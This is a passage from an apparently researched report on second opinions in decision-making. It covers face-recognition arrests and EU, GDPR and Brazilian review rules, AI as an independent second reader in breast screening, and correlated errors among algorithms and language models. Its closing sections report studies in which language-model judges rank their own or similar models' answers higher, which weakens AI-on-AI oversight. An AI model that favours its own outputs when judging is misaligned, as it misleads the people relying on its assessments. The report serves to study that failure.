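The system's help raised participants' accuracy, especially when they had only two seconds. But their average accuracy stayed below the system's own, and it fell when the system was wrong, whatever the time limit. Deciding first did not fully protect these participants from its errors, whereas most of Cabitza's doctors kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. One reason may be that participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the system's decision. The evidence is also weakened by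 an earlier experiment with an easier test, which showed the same pattern but without statistically significant results.

Hua and colleagues also review earlier experiments. In one, people followed an algorithm's labels even after being told to ignore them. In others, most participants missed the system's errors, and participants also overturned correct decisions. In principle, people and software could do better together than either does alone, if people corrected the software's mistakes and let it correct theirs. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reviews the few experiments on such teams and finds that they fall far short of this ideal.

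### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he had not committed. Several people had handled the face-recognition match that led police to him.

A shop's security video had recorded the thief in 2018. The Michigan State Police ran a still through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams among its candidates. An examiner sent his photo to the Detroit police as a lead, warning that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest.

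Detroit police then showed the photo, in a line-up of six, to a security contractor for the shop. She had seen the thief only on the video, but she picked out Williams. The police obtained a warrant and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The contractor compared the same poor footage and licence photo that the software had matched, so her opinion could not correct any fault in either. On paper, though, her choice looked like human confirmation of the software's lead.

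Hiding the software's answer from her would not have solved this problem. The software had searched a large database for faces that resembled the thief, so Williams probably looked more like the man in the video than the other five people in the line-up. Someone who chose the closest face would tend to choose him, even without knowing that the software had already chosen him. A first opinion can therefore shape a second one by determining which options the reviewer sees.

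Search software also presents people with unusually hard comparisons. Howard and colleagues point out that both humans and algorithms tend to confuse faces of the same gender, age and race, and that similar facial features may lead both to make mistakes. They describe a study in which people compared a face with eight candidates an algorithm had selected. Participants were right less than 70 per cent of the time.

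Evidence from outside the images would have been more useful. Williams later found that he had posted a video from his car at about the time of the theft, on his way home from work. If a detective had asked him where he was that day, the police might have discovered this before arresting him.

In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence. The second condition addresses the weakness in Williams's case better than requiring another person to look at the same photographs would.

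### What "separately" secures

Two people who have both seen the software's match do not give independent opinions, even if they never speak to each other. The match influences both in the same direction, and both are likely to have trouble telling the same look-alikes apart.

Suppose software produces 10,000 false matches and two people check each one. Based on Howard's figures, each person would wrongly confirm 19 per cent of these matches if they had not seen the software's answer and 25 per cent if they had.

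| False matches that both people confirm | Unrelated mistakes | Mistakes mostly on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has seen the software's answer | 361 | 650 |
| Both have seen it | 625 | 1,154 |

In the right-hand column, half the pairs are easy, and each person wrongly confirms only 2 per cent of them. The other half are look-alikes, and each person wrongly confirms 36 per cent of those without the software's answer and 48 per cent with it. The average error rates are the same as in the left-hand column, but far more false matches get past both people.

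The second person still helps. In the harder version, 1,154 false matches remain, compared with the 2,500 that a single checker who had seen the software's answer would confirm. But anyone who assumed that the two people made unrelated mistakes would expect only 625 to remain. Research on pairs of people gives some support for this concern. Howard and colleagues describe a study in which working in pairs helped people match faces, but the pairs did no better than their better member or did worse than independent errors would predict.

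The example also assumes that neither person knows the other's verdict. A second checker who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match can anchor on the colleague's answer as well as the algorithm's. A human's decision swayed Howard's volunteers as much as a computer's did, though none of them saw both at once.

The word "separately" seems to require each person to verify the match themselves. A manager could not satisfy the rule by signing for a colleague, and two people could hardly satisfy it by discussing the match and recording one joint decision. But Article 14(5) does not require either person to work without seeing the software's answer, or the second person to work without seeing the first person's. Confirming "that identification" in the ordinary way would even be difficult without knowing what it was.

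Recital 73, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act, makes the rule even less demanding. In the version from the Council of the European Union, the two people may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. It also says that the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically.

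The Act's record-keeping rules, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, require the logs to identify the people who verified a match. This makes it harder to invent a second checker and lets an investigator ask each person what they did. But the names do not show whether either person had already seen the other's answer.

An organisation could go further than the rule requires. It could mix each real match with several pairs that it knows show different but similar-looking people, remove the software's labels, and ask two people to judge every pair without seeing each other's answers. A third person could then compare their decisions. Howard and colleagues likewise suggest that forensic examiners could decide independently of the algorithm and leave a third party to combine the results.

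The known non-matches would also show how often each checker confirms a false match. Gathering this evidence takes a lot of resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) identifies this as one difficulty for regulators, who have to choose between simple checklists that may not work and more demanding empirical tests. A checklist could confirm that two names appear in the log without showing whether the two people stop mistakes, which a test with known non-matches could establish.

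Passport officers also have little time for extra comparisons. According to Hua and colleagues, passport control has reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. A detective with a photograph from a months-old theft cannot justify skipping extra comparisons for lack of time.

### The right to contest a decision

The two-person rule protects people whether or not they complain, and they may never learn that anyone checked a match. Data protection laws instead give the person affected a way to challenge an automated decision.

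Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards. Police investigations fall under a separate directive.

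Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan because its records show an unpaid debt. The applicant can ask for a human review and explain that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The reviewer works for the bank and normally knows that the software refused the loan, so the review is a poor second opinion in Ploug and Holm's sense. It is closer to an appeal, though the applicant may supply a fact that no reviewer could have found in the original file.

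Blinding this reviewer would defeat the purpose of the review. The applicant wants to dispute a particular decision, and a reviewer who did not know what the bank had decided, or why, could not respond to the objection.

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, as enacted in August 2018, gave people the right to have a "natural person" review decisions that were based solely on automated processing and affected their interests. That December, the president issued a provisional measure that kept the right to a review but removed the requirement that a person conduct it.

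When Congress turned the measure into Law 13.853 of 2019, it added a paragraph that would have restored human review and left the details to the data protection authority. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand.

Article 20 therefore allows a company to use another algorithm for the review. It does not expressly require that algorithm to be independent of the first, so a company could rerun the same locked model. A second algorithm with different data could be a real check, but the person would also need a way to submit evidence and have it considered.

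In December 2024 the Brazilian Senate approved a general AI bill that could restore human review for some decisions. Bill 2338 of 2023 would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to that review, subject to the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The bill still needed the approval of the Chamber of Deputies, so the Senate's vote alone did not change Article 20.

| Rule | Reviewer | Reviewer must be blind to the first answer? | Main reason for review |
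|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | At least two competent people | No | Preventing action on a false match |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A human from the organisation responsible | No | Letting the person be heard and contest the decision |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Person or machine | No | Letting the person have a decision reconsidered |

The AI Act requires the second check mainly for accuracy. Recital 73 cites the serious consequences of "an incorrect match", and an algorithm blind to the match might serve that aim better than a second person who had seen it. But Article 14(5), as worded, would not let the algorithm replace either person. The Act also requires the checkers to have authority, which suggests a concern with who can stop a decision as well as who is best at comparing faces.

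Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, people have the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Human intervention can correct errors, but the other two rights would matter even if the human reviewer were no more accurate than the software. Evidence that a second algorithm makes fewer mistakes is therefore a good reason to use one as a check, but not enough reason to remove the person who hears the complaint. Kempt and Nagel's case for answerability supports the same conclusion.

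The two kinds of review also need to happen at different times. Williams could dispute the match only after his arrest, when he held the picture of the thief beside his face and told the detectives it was not him. A better check of the match could have prevented the arrest, while a right to be heard afterwards could only shorten its consequences.

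## An algorithm as independent second reader in breast screening

Breast screening offers a cleaner test of a machine's second opinion than face recognition, where the people who check a match normally know what the software decided. In many European programmes two radiologists read each mammogram, often without seeing each other's answers. Researchers have replaced one of them with an algorithm that doesn't have access to the other reader's answer either. The algorithm finds about as many cancers as the radiologist it replaces, and possibly a few more. But people still settle the disagreements, and they dismiss some of the cancers that the algorithm caught.

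### How double reading works

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe the procedure at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm:

1. The hospital takes two X-ray views of each breast.
2. Two radiologists each judge the images normal or abnormal, without seeing the other's answer.
3. If both say normal, the woman receives a letter with the good news.
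4. If either says abnormal, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They may not be the two who read it first.
5. A recalled woman has further imaging, and a biopsy if doctors still suspect cancer.

Step 4 is arbitration, which programmes organise differently. In Australia, a third, highly experienced reader settles disagreements, according to *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*. Some British centres arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others also review the cases that both want to recall.

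Double reading isn't always blind either. At Karolinska University Hospital, also in Stockholm, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, as *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* explains. An algorithm that sees only the images would not be an equivalent replacement for that reader.

### One radiologist replaced in Stockholm

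In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, Dembrower and colleagues studied 55,581 women at Capio Sankt Göran between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and a commercial AI system each read every mammogram without access to the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as abnormal, the case went to a panel of two radiologists, who could see the AI's score and its outline of the suspicious area. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could count what each combination of readers would have found.

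| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women sent to the panel | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

In one trial, one radiologist and the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 9), with 4 per cent fewer recalls. The trial was designed to show only that the new pairing was not much worse, with a drop in detection of up to 15 per cent counted as acceptable.

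Subtracting the columns shows that the net gain of 11 cancers comes from 19 that only the AI flagged, minus eight that only the second radiologist flagged. A second reader is useful to the extent that it catches cancers the first one misses, and by this measure the AI did better than the second radiologist.

The AI gives each mammogram a score, and the size of the gain depends partly on the threshold chosen for calling a mammogram abnormal. The researchers used older mammograms to set the threshold in advance, at a level expected to make the new pairing find 2 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. A stricter threshold would have sent fewer women to the panel and probably found fewer cancers.

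The counting also has a weakness, because the panels always knew about all three readings, including the second radiologist's, which would not exist if the AI had replaced that radiologist. Some of the 261 women might not have been recalled without that extra reading. On the other hand, when only the AI flagged a finding, the panel had to weigh it against two radiologists who had seen nothing, instead of one. Dembrower and colleagues think the trial probably underestimates the AI for this reason.

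The hospital has since replaced one of its two readers with the AI in routine screening. Lunit, the AI's manufacturer, announced in Imaging Technology News (2024) that reading time had fallen by 36 per cent and detection had improved. Lunit also helped fund the original trial, so an independent evaluation would be more persuasive.

### Newer studies in Germany and Britain

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at six German sites. Two radiologists and a different AI system read each mammogram blind, and a panel that could see the AI's result reviewed every mammogram that any of the three had flagged. The two radiologists found 105 cancers with 689 recalls. Adding the AI raised the totals to 115 cancers and 838 recalls.

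The researchers also estimated the results of replacing one radiologist with the AI. The AI and the remaining radiologist would have found about 110 cancers, with 704 recalls. The difference in detection between this pairing and two radiologists could easily be due to chance.

Of the ten cancers that only the AI flagged, nine were invasive, all of a relatively low-risk type. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. These numbers are too small to establish a pattern, but they show why a count of cancers can mislead. Some slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the patient, and finding them exposes her to unnecessary treatment.

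*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from two London centres. The researchers kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's with that of Google's AI, and asked 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. They excluded images the AI could not process, which left 45,602 women. The human pairing detected 7.6 cancers per 1,000 women and the pairing with AI detected 7.8, which was not a significant difference. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was also nearly the same.

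A companion study of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), had more promising results. It simulated replacing the second reader and estimated that detection would rise by 17.7 per cent. The two studies used different sets of women, but the gap suggests that a simulation can overestimate the results achieved when real people arbitrate. The researchers also ran the AI at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, and found that its threshold needed resetting for the new images.

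Whether an algorithm outperforms a human reader also depends on which reader it replaces. In a Danish simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first, so the researchers expected that replacing them would reduce detection somewhat.

Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that a much larger trial, of 700,000 women at 30 British sites, is examining whether software can replace the second reader.

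The best-known trial of AI in breast screening is Sweden's MASAI, in which the AI sorted mammograms by risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. The radiologists could see the AI's marks, and the AI never gave an independent opinion, so the trial did not test it as an independent second reader.

MASAI shows that radiologists who see a good system's output can do at least as well as two who work without it, even though planted errors misled radiologists badly in the mammography experiment described earlier. Among nearly 106,000 women, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). False alarms were similar in both groups. However, MASAI's radiologists were mostly experienced, and The Straits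 Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* quotes Jessie Gommers, the MASAI paper's first author, as saying that the study does not support replacing health-care staff with AI.

### What panels do with findings that only the AI raised

Using an AI as second reader roughly halves the number of human readings, but it creates more disagreements. At one of Warren's two centres, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already reviewed every recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation with 275,900 cases, estimated that arbitrations would rise from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent of all cases. Human readers still save time overall, but they spend a larger share of it on arbitration, where, unlike in blind reading, they can see which opinion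 came from the AI and which from a human.

In Stockholm, the panel treated the AI's findings more sceptically than a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a later analysis of 54,991 women from the trial. The panel recalled 14.2 per cent of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6 per cent of those whom only the AI had flagged. When two of the three readers flagged a woman, the panel recalled her in 57.2 per cent of cases if both readers were radiologists and 38.6 per cent if one was the AI.

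Yet among the women the panel recalled, 22 per cent of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those flagged by one radiologist alone. The panel seems to have demanded stronger evidence before recalling women flagged only by the AI.

The German trial gives a different picture. Subtracting the published totals produces comparable figures for the two countries.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Sent to panel | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
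|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm: at least one radiologist | 4,104 | 1,629 (40%) | 250 (15%) |
| Stockholm: AI only | 1,898 | 87 (5%) | 19 (22%) |
| Germany: at least one radiologist | 1,403 | 689 (49%) | 105 (15%) |
| Germany: AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (7%) |

Both panels dismissed most of the cases that only the AI flagged. That alone is not evidence of bias, because the radiologists' rows include mammograms that two or three readers found suspicious. But the German panel recalled a larger share of the AI-only cases and found cancer in fewer of them, so there is no sign that it held the AI to a higher standard than the radiologists.

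Even in Stockholm, the high hit rate does not prove that the panel dismissed many cancers. The AI might have flagged a few obvious tumours and many harmless spots, in which case a good panel would recall few women and most of its dismissals would be right. Finding out requires following up the women it did not recall.

### What happened to the dismissed women

A biopsy can show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but doctors don't take biopsies from women the panel has cleared. Screening programmes find out whether those women had cancer from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings, and from cancers found at the next screening. Neither the Stockholm trial nor the German one had this follow-up data when it was published. Warren and colleagues did, because they used old mammograms and could check what happened over the following 39 months.

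The table shows how many cancers each pairing flagged and how many remained after the panel decided. The counts come from the percentages in the paper.

| When the cancer was found | Total | Two humans: flagged, then recalled | Human and AI: flagged, then recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 352, then 326 | 349, then 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21, then 8 | 44, then 12 |
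| At the next screening | 235 | 30, then 13 | 80, then 19 |

The first row favours the humans because a human reader originally flagged these cancers. The other two rows are more revealing. The pairing with AI flagged 124 cancers that doctors did not find until later, while the human pairing flagged 51. Arbitration reduced these figures to 31 and 21, cutting the AI pairing's lead from 73 cancers to 10.

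In total, the panels rejected the AI's recalls of 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the 39 months, and of 2,307 women who did not. Accepting all of these recalls would have meant recalling about 26 women for each cancer, whereas the centres' ordinary recalls found one cancer for every five or six women. A panel that dismisses the AI's findings is usually right, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to accept them all.

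The AI had not always located the cancer, either. Experts had marked the tumour's position for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had outlined the right place in 44 of these cases, though in 20 of them it had also outlined other places. In 36 it had outlined only the wrong place, so the panel was right to reject what it was shown. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located only one of them. Some of the later cancers may not have existed at the time of screening.

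Panels dismiss cancers even when no AI is involved. In the Norwegian programme, *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* found that women whose mammograms a panel had discussed and dismissed were more likely to have cancer later than women whom both radiologists had cleared. In Warren's study, the panels dismissed 59 per cent of the later cancers flagged by the human pairing and 75 per cent of those flagged by the pairing with AI. Most of these dismissals therefore seem to happen because the cancers are hard to recognise, though panels may also be more likely to dismiss a finding if it comes from the AI.

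### Distrust or good judgment?

A panel might discount the AI for several reasons. The arbitrators in Warren's study could compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, which the AI did not use. If a spot had not changed in three years, they had a good reason to ignore it. The AI also tended to leave more stray marks on the images of women with cancer whom the panels wrongly dismissed, which may have made its correct marks less credible. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that in Stockholm, knowing two human readers had found nothing "nudged" the panel towards dismissal. If so, the panel was anchoring on human opinions at the expense of the AI's.

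Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether knowing the source of the first reading matters. Four radiologists each reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with a first reader's marks already on the screen. The researchers randomly assigned each case a first reading from the AI or from a radiologist, and told the reviewer the source in only half of the cases. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal the source.

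After the researchers controlled for whether the first reading was correct, the reviewers' odds of reaching the correct answer were about twice as high when the AI had read first as when a radiologist had. They were better at correcting the AI's mistakes, mainly its false alarms. But they also rejected 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a radiologist had.

Reviewers knew that the AI had made the mark in seven of those 13 cases and did not know in the other six, so distrust of the AI label is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The AI's correct marks may have been on less obvious tumours, most of which were small, or its false alarms elsewhere on the image may have discouraged reviewers from accepting them. Thirteen cases from a set with far more cancer than normal screening are not enough to establish the cause. One of the researchers also works for the AI's manufacturer.

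Removing the labels before arbitration would stop a panel from favouring a reading because it came from a colleague, but the panel might still miss most of these cancers. It could even make arbitration worse, since reviewers in this experiment corrected more errors when they knew who had made the first reading (19.1 per cent of cases, compared with 13.6 per cent when they did not).

The reviewers were still far from independent of the first readings they saw. Across both kinds of first reading, they accepted 201 of 394 false alarms. They also missed the cancer in 32 of the 52 readings where the first reader had missed it, though those cancers may have been hard to see.

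Warren and colleagues suggest giving arbitrators more information, such as the AI's confidence in each mark and the kind of abnormality it has detected. They also mention recalling women without arbitration when the AI is very confident. Removing arbitration altogether would be a mistake. In Stockholm, recalling every woman whom the radiologist or the AI had flagged would have meant 4,972 recalls instead of 1,556.

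### Decisions that no later cancer can check

In every trial that replaced the second reader with AI, the first reader was human. The AI was valuable because it and the radiologists each detected cancers that the other missed. If the first reader were also an algorithm, the second might miss the same cancers, and these trials don't show how often that would happen.

Screening is also an unusually narrow task. The reader looks at a standard set of images and decides only whether to recall the woman, and developers can train an AI on tens of thousands of past cases with known outcomes. By contrast, a child-abuse hotline receives allegations that no standard form can capture, and the choice about blood thinners in the embolism case depended partly on what the patient valued.

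Many mistakes in breast screening can eventually come to light. A woman whom the panel wrongly dismissed may return with a tumour in the place the AI marked, and researchers can then ask why nobody acted on the mark. When a judge requires unnecessary bail, or a bank refuses a loan that the applicant would have repaid, no later event reveals the error. In those fields, an arbitrator could keep dismissing correct second opinions, from a person or a machine, without anyone finding out.

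## When two algorithms make the same mistakes

A second algorithm that doesn't receive the first one's answer can't be influenced by it, but it may still make the same mistake. Developers may have trained both on the same images or the same faulty labels, or both may receive the same incomplete file. A person who has seen the first answer may also repeat its mistake by deferring to it. Whether the second algorithm or the person catches more errors depends on which of these problems is worse.

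A similar problem predates language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs fail on the hard ones.

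Two algorithms are therefore independent only if neither has access to the other's answer and the second is right on many of the cases that the first gets wrong.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared mistakes is shared training data. If two companies train their software on the same scans, and few of those scans show a rare tumour, both products may miss that tumour. Language models have even more in common, because their developers all draw on the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a 2026 study of forecasting, suggests that the models are also similar because developers tune them in similar ways using human feedback and because they share a basic design, the transformer.

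*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some correlation would be expected among human forecasters too, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

An algorithm learns any mistakes in its labels, the answers that developers attach to training cases. Pathologists often disagree about early melanomas. If the pathologists who labelled the training images tended to call harmless moles cancerous, two products trained on those labels could both make that mistake. Testing the products against the same pathologists' labels would not reveal the problem, because the mistakes would count as correct answers.

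Software from two vendors may also be built on the same model, because a company can adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. A hospital might not know this unless it asked.

Sometimes the mistake comes from errors or gaps in the case file, as with the hotline's broken database queries. Using a second algorithm with a different design does little to prevent such mistakes.

### Wrong answers that match

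*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace, to measure how often language models make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, it counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers that matched | Expected from random choice |
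|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have by picking wrong options at random. But random choice is an easy baseline to beat. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so even two students who had never met might choose the same one.

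These figures do not directly show how often a second model would confirm a first model's mistake. The second model would have to get the same question wrong and choose the same wrong answer. Suppose it is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong and, when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, as on Helm. The second model then confirms 30 per cent of the first model's errors. On another 20 per cent of those errors, both models are wrong but disagree, which at least alerts someone to a problem.

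Buying the second model from a different company helps only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other characteristics, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more often on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Most of the agreement remained between models that shared neither company nor architecture.

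A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Two of Meta's models, one of which appears to be based on the other, matched on 97 per cent.

Using a different type of program may not prevent shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster programs for marking work against a set of criteria. The two made correlated errors, but the data could not establish whether the cause was shared training, ambiguous criteria or something else.

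To test how shared judgments could affect job applicants, Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 employers used different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if each employer had chosen at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so 0.3 per cent is not a sensible target. But if one model wrongly rejects an applicant, opinions from the other 19 may help much less than one would expect.

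Extra copies of the same model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies have the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy.

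The correction starts from the agreement that two unrelated models would reach by chance. Suppose each model is right on 90 per cent of questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81 per cent and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they are right or wrong together on 82 per cent. Similarity is the agreement above that level, as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

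If these two models were both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The second model would then be wrong on 55 of every 100 questions that the first got wrong. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, improves on this simple formula by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for the probability each model gives to each option.

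The researchers applied CAPA to 130 models from HuggingFace's leaderboard and sorted them into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so a company's reuse of its own work could not explain the result. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

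Stronger models can be the better choice even when they share a larger proportion of their errors. Suppose two weak models each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and share 30 of those errors, while two strong models each get 40 wrong and share 24. The strong models share 60 per cent of their errors, compared with 30 per cent for the weak ones, but six fewer mistakes go unnoticed. The second opinion is less useful with the strong pair, however, since it catches only 16 of the first model's errors instead of 70.

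### Similar models or hard cases?

Two unrelated models may still fail on the same questions because some questions are hard for any model. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, accounted for this when they reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Nikhil Garg co-wrote both this paper and Kim's.

They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

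However, this method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classes the affected questions as hard and misses the shared fault. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found little excess agreement between them, but it grew as they added models from other companies.

Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for HELM. On HuggingFace, where the developers are more varied, the models clustered more by origin than by strength in particular subjects. The researchers take this as evidence that some of the similarity is real.

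The dispute matters less to a patient than to a researcher. If two algorithms give the same wrong diagnosis, the patient is just as badly off even if they did so because the case was hard. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are hard, and two otherwise unrelated algorithms each get 60 of those wrong, along with 40 of the 900 easy ones. Both would be wrong on about 38 cases, compared with about ten if every case were equally difficult.

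The remedy depends on why the algorithms make the same mistakes. Choosing a less similar model may reduce errors that come from shared training, but a hard case may need another test. A human reviewer may also get a hard case wrong, so the algorithms' matching errors do not by themselves prove that a person would do better.

### Shared errors in medicine

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, almost all of which included X-rays or other images. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed, and all seven systems failed the same 11 cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture.

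With failure rates this high, unrelated systems would also fail together on about six of the 32 cases. When one system failed a case, another failed it roughly 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 79 per cent expected if their failures were unrelated. Most of the overlap therefore reflects how badly all the systems did. The 11 multiple-choice cases provide better evidence of similarity, since most of the systems chose the same wrong option in nine of them. This may exaggerate the similarity, because several of the wrong options were answers that systems had given without options to choose from.

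The researchers chose these cases because they expected them to defeat pattern-matching, and they did not test human doctors on them. The results show that a second vendor's algorithm may offer little protection on hard cases, but not how often this happens in ordinary practice or whether a person would have caught more errors.

Amoei and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues that compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases. Two models' errors were more alike than a physician's and a model's. This supports having a language model's work reviewed by a physician who hasn't seen the model's answer, provided that the physician is accurate enough.

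People and algorithms share some errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared two algorithms' and two dermatologists' assessments of skin lesions with biopsy results. The algorithms were more likely to both be wrong about lesions that both dermatologists got wrong. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two algorithms on cancers that two radiologists had missed. Amoei and colleagues cite that study as evidence that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

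### Judges that favour similar models

A hospital might ask a language model to assess an existing answer instead of judging the case afresh. A model in that role may favour answers that resemble its own.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family scored a smaller Qwen model at 71 per cent and a Llama model at 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Shared mistakes could explain this without any preference for a familiar style, because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark that mistake as correct.

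Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight anonymised answers. A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared that rank with the average rank the other seven models gave the same answer.

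On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias was about the same when the researchers removed the marking criteria. Naming each answer's author reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not solve the problem. A review by physicians is incomplete, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were clinically better.

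A different model from the same family may not be a neutral judge either. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of models, with no model judging its own answers. Support for an answer was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Judges tended to favour text they assigned a higher probability. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, though it does not prove that familiarity was the cause.

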